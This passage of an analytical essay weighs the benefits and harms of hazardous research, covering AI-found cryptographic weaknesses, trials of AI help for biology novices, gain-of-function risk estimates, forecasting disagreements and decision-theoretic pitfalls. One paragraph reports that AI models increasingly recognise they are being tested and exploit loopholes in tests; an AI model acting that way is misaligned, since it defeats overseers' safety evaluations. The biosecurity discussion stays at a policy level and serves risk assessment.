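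Anthropic and OpenAI later said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 5 December 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in codes that protect the internet. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, but the fact that two rivals made such discoveries within months suggests that others with similar models could too. They also argued, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

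This version of the "somebody else" argument can change the sign of the expected value, because an adversary who finds a weakness in secret does harm without helping defenders. However, both companies have an interest in continuing the research, and they have withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Outsiders therefore can't check how far apart the discoveries were, which would be some of the best evidence of how soon an adversary might follow.

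The US government may be less willing to accept the argument. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who say the National Security Agency (NSA) is considering sweeping limits on such research by AI companies. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, summarises a Reuters report that the agency has already stopped the companies' work and wants a "first look" at findings from any that continues. Soghoian thinks telling the companies to stop is unwise and won't work.

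Officials have kept the details secret, but everyone learned from the announcement that weaknesses exist. In the technique test, that would be the entire positive result. Soghoian also describes how the programmer Filippo Valsorda looked at which codes the NSA singled out in its guidance and inferred what kind of attack the companies might have found. Partial secrecy has caused other problems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets, and Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed and disruptive change of codes.

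Defenders can already switch to the new quantum-resistant standards, but adoption is slow. The standards protect about 70% of UK internet traffic, according to the British official. Matishak and Martin give US government deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. The NSA also warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. If a weakness becomes known, switching standards won't protect the data they have already collected.

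### AI help for novices in biology

In biology, there is good evidence on the narrower question of whether people with little training can do more with AI's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

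In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the trial measured the lower edge of the Goldilocks zone, where people have the information but may lack the skill to use it. Its result is mildly reassuring about how many people could have acted on a leaked finding in 2025. But a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect on difficult tasks. Suppose each group had about 75 people and AI help raised the completion rate from 5% to 10%. We would expect about four successes without AI and seven or eight with it, a difference that usually wouldn't be statistically significant.

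The trial also can't show how much the same novices would gain from the much stronger models of late 2026, or how much any model would help people with some laboratory training, who may be closer to succeeding. Better models could widen the Goldilocks zone by helping less skilled people apply a result. They could also narrow it from above by letting more people make the discovery themselves. A leak would then help skilled attackers less and unskilled attackers more.

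Defence may also be harder in biology than in software. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, so early warning may not lead to protection. If so, a laboratory would need a low $q$ even if only a few people could use its result.

### What to measure

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. The two that matter most for choosing experiments are how long hostile actors take to get the knowledge by any route and how long defenders take to put protection in place.

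For software, researchers could record how often and how soon a second person finds the same flaw, and compare that with the time until most users have installed the patch. They would also need to check for attacks that use the flaw, because a hostile actor who finds it won't report it.

In cryptography, companies could record each discovery with a dated hash like Hoskinson's, adding enough random text that nobody could guess the contents. Once it was safe to reveal the discoveries, the dates would show how long other companies took to make the same ones. These records would leave out secret discoveries by governments, so they would probably overstate how long secrets last.

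In biology, the most useful step would be to repeat the novice trial with current models, more participants and a separate group with some training. The trial would show who could use a result if it leaked, but not how quickly a vaccine or treatment would follow. Researchers could estimate that from past outbreaks and exercises with harmless microbes.

These times would settle the question for the technique test, where the harm is known. If protection typically arrives in less than two-thirds of the time a secret lasts, the test is worth running even if every positive result eventually leaks. If protection takes longer, the decision depends on whether the laboratory can keep $q$ low enough.

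## Whether the harm can be estimated well enough

In the technique test, the harm to society from a successful attempt is exactly 50. No laboratory has a figure that precise for a real experiment, but a rough one may be enough. At a prior of 0.2, a public test stops being worth running when the harm rises above 20, so society only needs to know whether it is above that level. Estimates from 40 to 60 would settle the question because they are all above 20, but a range of 5 to 500 includes values on both sides.

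Weighing an experiment's harm against its benefit requires a numerical estimate of the harm on the same scale as the benefit, whereas a veto requires only a ranking of experiments by hazard and some agreement about how much hazard is too much.

### Accidents, misuse and published results

Gryphon Scientific's assessment of risky influenza and coronavirus research shows which parts of the harm are easiest to estimate. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) divides the eight-month study, which Casagrande led, into a quantitative assessment of accidents, a "semi-quantitative" assessment of deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits. The study measured how much the risk changes when a laboratory works with a modified strain instead of a natural one. The hazard penalty likewise includes only the harm an experiment adds.

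The risk from accidents was the easiest to estimate. As Farquhar and colleagues explain, an accident must go through a series of known steps to start a pandemic, and analysts can estimate the probability of each step from past accidents and models of how diseases spread. Misuse is harder to estimate because analysts also have to guess what people intend and what they can do. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, Gryphon used different approaches for attacks on laboratories and misuse of published research. Gryphon quantified some kinds of misuse, but not the risk from published information, which is the estimate a hazard penalty requires.

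Benefits were even harder to estimate, and the study described them only in words. Farquhar and colleagues cite the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus as an example. Critics called the promised benefits vague, but the scientists who reconstructed the virus later argued that their work had helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic.

More recent studies estimate how much risk rises when dangerous knowledge becomes easier to use. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI systems that would enable many more science graduates to mount a biological attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) reviewed the work and gave similar medians, but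 with high uncertainty. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities.

The two rises, 0.85 and 1.2 percentage points, are fairly close, although they concern different events. But both studies are about a broad increase in what many people can do. To count this harm against a single experiment, someone would still have to estimate how much of the increase that experiment would cause.

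The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a more general "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Pre-release testing has also become less reliable, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An assessor who can't tell what a model enables people to do will also struggle to say who could use a new result.

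### The returns to science as a whole

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, puts the benefits and harms of science as a whole on one scale by comparing a world in which science continues as normal with one in which it stops for a year. The year of science raises everyone's income by 0.25% from then on and produces about 56% of a normal year's gain in life expectancy. These benefits take an average of 74 years to arrive: 20 for a discovery to become a technology and 54 for the technology to spread around the world.

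The harm is that a "time of perils" arrives a year sooner. Clancy assumes that from about 2038 small groups will be able to engineer deadly viruses, which adds $d$ to everyone's annual probability of dying. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, for instance through advanced AI, that past trends no longer help predict a policy's effects.

Clancy's values for $d$ come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which superforecasters and subject experts exchanged arguments and then gave probabilities for various disasters. From these, he derives an added annual risk of death of 0.0021% for the superforecasters and 0.0385% for the experts. In his terms, the superforecasters expected the equivalent of an extra Covid-19 pandemic every 48 years, and the experts expected one every two and a half years.

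The disagreement matters little if the pandemics can't end civilisation. In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year using the superforecasters' figure, and 48 times as much using the experts'. Science would break even only if the added risk were about 0.13% a year, roughly equivalent to repeating Covid-19's 2021 death toll every year. A simpler model of health raises the returns to 326 and 239.

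Extinction changes this. Let $B$ be the value of a year of science without extinction, $d_x$ the added annual probability of extinction, and $F$ the value of everything that would happen after the present era. To a close approximation, the net value of the year is

$$B-d_xF.$$

Clancy measures $F$ in years of present welfare, each equal to the total utility of everyone alive today over one year. His break-even figures imply that $B$ is about 0.030 years (11 days) with the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.021 years (8 days) with the experts'. The result then depends on $d_x$, which is 143 times higher in the experts' forecasts than in the superforecasters', and on $F$, which nobody can measure. If future welfare is discounted by 0.2% a year, a rate Clancy cites from another study, his formula gives an $F$ of about 1,750 years.

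| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added annual risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on science, leaving out extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Added annual risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of the future at which science breaks even | 19,000 years | 95 years |
| Gain from a year of science, leaving out extinction | 11 days | 8 days |
| Loss from extinction risk, if the future is worth 1,750 years | 1 day | 145 days |

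So the sign depends on the probability, at most about one in 4,000 a year, of an event that has never happened. The experts' figure also comes from only 14 people.

People disagree just as much about how to value the future. One reader of Clancy's summary of an earlier version objected that a constant discount rate settles the question in advance. Even at about 0.5% a year, a civilisation 10,000 years from now counts for less than a billionth of a billionth of one today. Others replied that nobody can predict a decision's effects that far ahead.

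### Whose forecast to believe

Clancy gives the superforecasters about a 3 in 4 chance of being right. People in the tournament who were best at predicting what others would say gave lower probabilities of extinction, so they may have understood the arguments better. The pessimists also seem pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of a natural catastrophe such as an asteroid strike or supervolcano killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. In an earlier study, experts gave probabilities for biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. The midpoints of their ranges added up to 2.75 attacks, but only one took place.

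This last piece of evidence is weak, as Clancy acknowledges. If 2.75 was the right expectation, there was still about a 24% chance of seeing one attack or none. The tournament's results don't settle the question either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have an answer so far. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relation to beliefs about long-term risk. The superforecasters did worse on AI, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for the experts. This counts against Clancy's preference for the superforecasters, because he expects AI to lower the barriers to biological weapons.

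Even if the experts are right, Clancy sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and an even chance that faster science would help people find defences. That leaves a probability of about 6% that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He declines to turn this into an expected value, because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience. The calculation would multiply the experts' extinction risk by 6%, which gives about 0.0014% a year. At that risk, science breaks even if the future is worth about 2,000 years of present welfare. A future worth 1,750 years is close to that, so faster science can have an expected value near zero even when it is very likely to do good. The calculation leaves out any lives that faster science would save by shortening the danger.

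The estimates also depend on the modelling. In the 2023 version, Clancy put the return on science at 220 and, using the experts' forecasts, the break-even value of the future at about 400 years. The 2024 revision cut the return to between 60 and 70 and the break-even value to about 100 years.

The forecasts agree more on which dangers are greater than on how great they are. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the superforecasters' median probability of extinction as 0.0018% from natural pathogens and 0.01% from engineered ones. The biorisk experts' medians were 0.01% and 1%. Both groups thought engineered pathogens more dangerous, although their estimates of that danger differed a hundredfold. This favours a veto somewhat, since people who exaggerate every risk may still rank the risks correctly. But a veto set at 0.1% would apply to engineered pathogens under the experts'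 estimate and not under the superforecasters'.

### The best-looking experiment

Choosing between experiments makes errors worse, even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a system has ten candidates, each of which would really leave society worse off by 1. It estimates the net value of each with a standard error of 2 and runs the one that looks best. On average, the highest of ten such estimates is 1.54 standard errors too high, so the chosen experiment appears to be worth

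$$-1+1.54\times2\approx+2.$$

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Each estimate is unbiased, but the system picks the experiment whose value it overestimates most. With a thousand candidates, the best would appear to be worth about +5.5, so a system that searches more widely will overestimate its choice by more. It will also tend to choose experiments whose harm is hardest to estimate, because their errors are largest.

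A veto has the same weakness. Suppose ten experiments each have an expected harm of 14, and the system estimates each harm with a standard error of 4. If the veto blocks any experiment whose estimated harm exceeds 10, each has a 16% chance of passing, and at least one will pass with 82% probability. Insurance has a similar weakness, because a laboratory that buys the cheapest cover will often buy it from the company that most underestimated the risk. Farquhar and colleagues hope that insurers' awareness of this "winner's curse" will help keep their prices accurate.

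The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what is typical of similar experiments. If their true values have an average of $m$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$, an estimate $x$ with standard error $s$ should become

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(x-m).$$

With $m=-1$, $\tau=1$ and $s=2$, the system moves only a fifth of the way from the average to the estimate. An apparent value of +2 becomes $-1+0.2\times3=-0.4$, so the system rejects the experiment. An experiment now needs a raw estimate above +4 to pass. The chance that at least one of ten experiments worth −1 passes is only 6%.

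Shrinking also makes most good experiments fail. An experiment with a true value of +1 would have a 69% chance of passing on its raw estimate, but only a 7% chance after shrinking. Correct warnings are weakened too, since an estimate of −9 becomes −2.6. Shrinking also requires values for $m$ and $\tau$. For software flaws, these could come from thousands of past cases, but for a new kind of catastrophe there are no past cases.

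### Ten judges of one experiment

The same errors cause trouble when many laboratories consider one experiment. Suppose it is really worth −1, and ten systems judge it independently, each with a standard error of 2. A system approves the experiment if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 0.31. The probability that at least one of the ten approves is

$$1-0.6915^{10}\approx97.5\%.$$

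If the result becomes public, one approval is enough to do the damage. The most optimistic laboratory therefore decides for everybody, even if every laboratory is careful and well-meaning. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

The laboratories can avoid this by averaging their ten estimates and following the result, which has a lower standard error of 0.63.

| Rule | Chance that an experiment worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an experiment worth +1 goes ahead |
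|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten may run it | 97.5% | over 99.9% |
| One laboratory decides alone | 31% | 69% |
| One laboratory decides, after shrinking its estimate | 0.6% | 7% |
| All follow the average estimate | 6% | 94% |
| All ten must approve | under 0.001% | 2.5% |

Following the average does well on both counts because it uses ten times as much information. The tournament gives some support for this, since the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. Giving every laboratory a veto is too strict because it blocks a good experiment 97.5% of the time.

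Averaging works much less well if the judges make the same mistakes. If half the variance of each judge's error is common to all ten, averaging still leads them to approve the bad experiment 25% of the time. If all ten laboratories use copies of one AI model, they may effectively have one opinion. The chance that at least one of them runs the experiment is then only 31%, but they can't reduce it by consulting each other.

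Deferring also means telling the other laboratories about the experiment, which is risky if the idea is dangerous. And every laboratory has to cooperate, because a single one that ignores the average can still publish the result.

### A danger missing from the model

Shrinking and averaging deal with noisy estimates, but a worse problem is a danger left out of the calculation. Suppose a study of coatings is worth 0.5 units to society but has a 3% chance of revealing, as a side effect, that the dangerous technique works. The hostile actor would then do 50 units of harm, so the study has an expected harm of 1.5 and a net value of −1.

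If the system's model of coatings contains no such side effect, its predictive distribution gives that result a probability of zero. The result never appears in the system's simulations, however many it runs, so the system estimates the added harm at zero. A larger exchange rate would still multiply zero, and a veto based on the same estimate would let the study through.

Averaging several laboratories' models helps only if at least one of them includes the side effect. Designers could also assign a probability and a harm to results that nobody has listed. But if this added expected harm were the same for every experiment, it wouldn't change their ranking. To be useful, it has to be higher in fields where surprises have been more dangerous, which again requires a record of past surprises.

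### What robust and risk-averse designs guard against

Two methods from 2026 promise more cautious designs. Shen and Huan (2026), in *Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, subtract a penalty for unpredictability. If $U(\xi)$ is a design's expected utility and $V(\xi)$ is the variance of its utility across possible results, the system maximises

$$U(\xi)-\kappa V(\xi),$$

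where a larger $\kappa$ means more caution. Their tests all use information gain as the utility. In a simple linear problem, moderate caution made no difference, because the most informative design was still the best. In a nonlinear one, the design with the highest average gain was much less predictable than a close rival, and a $\kappa$ of 0.2 was enough to change the choice.

They then looked for the source of a simulated contaminant. A single sensor gave the most information on average when placed in a corner of the area, but it gave little when the source was near the opposite corner. As they chose more cautiously, the best position moved to the middle of an edge and then towards the centre, which modestly reduced the average information.

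In the technique test at a prior of 0.2, a positive result from the perfect test provides 2.32 bits and a negative one 0.32, so the variance is 0.64 and the score is $0.722-0.64\kappa$. The coarser test, which is worth +1 to society, has a variance of only 0.007 and scores higher if $\kappa$ is above about 0.77. But this ranking is right only by luck, because the method penalizes variance in surprise and doesn't measure harm. At a prior of 0.8, a public perfect test is worth +2, yet it has exactly the same score as at 0.2.

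Abdulsamad and colleagues guard against a wrong model. They treat design as a game in which the experimenter chooses experiments and an imaginary opponent, "nature", changes the true probabilities so that she learns as little as possible. Nature may depart from her model only by a limited amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The experimenter's best reply is to trust her data less. If she runs design $\xi$ and sees result $y$, she updates her beliefs by

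$$q(\theta\mid y,\xi)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,\xi)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Values near 1 give the ordinary rule, and as $\alpha$ falls towards 0, the worst-case information gain of every design falls to nothing.

At $\alpha=0.5$, the perfect technique test scores 0.556 bits instead of 0.722, and the coarser test scores 0.191. No value of $\alpha$ would rank the coarser test first, because it is a garbled version of the perfect one. The worst case here is that the experimenter learns less from a test than she hoped, which someone worried about the hostile actor would welcome.

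Both methods could protect society if designers included the harm function $h$ in them. In the mean–variance formula, the utility could be the benefit minus the harm. An experiment with a 20% chance of causing 50 units of harm would then score worse than one certain to cause 10, although the expected harm is the same. However, penalizing variance also lowers the score of an experiment that might turn out better than expected. Shen and Huan suggest extending the method to other measures of risk, such as the average of the worst outcomes.

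In the maximin game, nature could choose the probabilities that do society the most harm. Raising the probability of a dangerous result from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 takes a divergence of only 0.05 bits, so even a small allowance for error would multiply the charge by a hundred. This might be sensible for a catastrophe, but it could also rule out a lot of harmless research, and someone has to choose the allowance in advance. The game would still miss the side effect of the coating study, which had zero probability under the model. Giving such a result any probability makes the divergence infinite, so no finite allowance permits it.

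### Rough numbers or none

Farquhar and colleagues argue that an explicit estimate of risk is better than an implicit one, even when it is highly uncertain. Making the estimate explicit lets people see where they disagree, and people judge small probabilities badly by intuition. A committee that refuses to give a number still makes an implicit judgement. If it approves a test with a benefit of 4, it has acted as if the expected harm were below 4.

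A precise-looking figure can make a dangerous experiment seem safe. Suppose an assessor estimates the harm at 3 but thinks 0.3 and 30 are just as likely. An experiment with a benefit of 4 appears worth running if we compare it with the median harm, 3, but it isn't worth running because the average harm is about 11. Estimates of rare disasters are often this lopsided, and forecasters usually report medians. A person reading the report might notice the wide range, but a system that receives only the number 3 will use it as if it were exact.

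This uncertainty is a good reason to give the system the whole range of estimates and to average over it before comparing harm with benefit. It is a weaker reason to do without numbers, because a committee working from intuition faces the same uncertainty and can hide it more easily. For ordinary harms, a rough estimate seems better than none. For the most extreme harms, where estimates differ by a factor of 143, a small calculated benefit shouldn't be enough to approve an experiment. Clancy reaches a similar view for science policy. He would use separate policies to speed up science and to reduce the risks of new technology, and he treats research such as the influenza experiments as a possible exception that needs individual attention.

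### What track record would settle it

Estimating the risk by counting catastrophes would take far too long. Suppose the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic is either 0.3% or 1.5%, the median expert's estimates without and with better AI. A year without an epidemic is only about 1.2% more likely at the lower risk, so it would take about 250 years without one to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. The results will show who predicts events several years ahead, but probably not who is right about extinction.

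Laboratories could learn much sooner from smaller harms. Before each experiment, a system would list every harmful consequence it could identify, such as a leak or an attempt at misuse, and estimate its probability and the damage it would do. Independent assessors would later check what happened. If the system gave each of a thousand software flaws a 2% chance of being exploited, and its estimates were accurate, attackers would have exploited about 20 of them. The assessors should score the chosen experiments separately from the full list of candidates, because the optimizer's curse affects only the chosen ones.

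A system that fails this test might still be fit to veto experiments. If most of the harm came from the tenth of experiments it had rated most hazardous, its ranking would be useful even if its probabilities were ten times too high. Assessors should also count the harmful results missing from the system's list, since even perfect estimates for the listed results would not account for them.

Testing a system on software flaws could show that it is too unreliable to estimate even common harms, which a laboratory should know before trusting it with rare ones. Success wouldn't prove that the system could judge the harm from a pandemic, where the attackers, the defences and the scale of the damage are all different.
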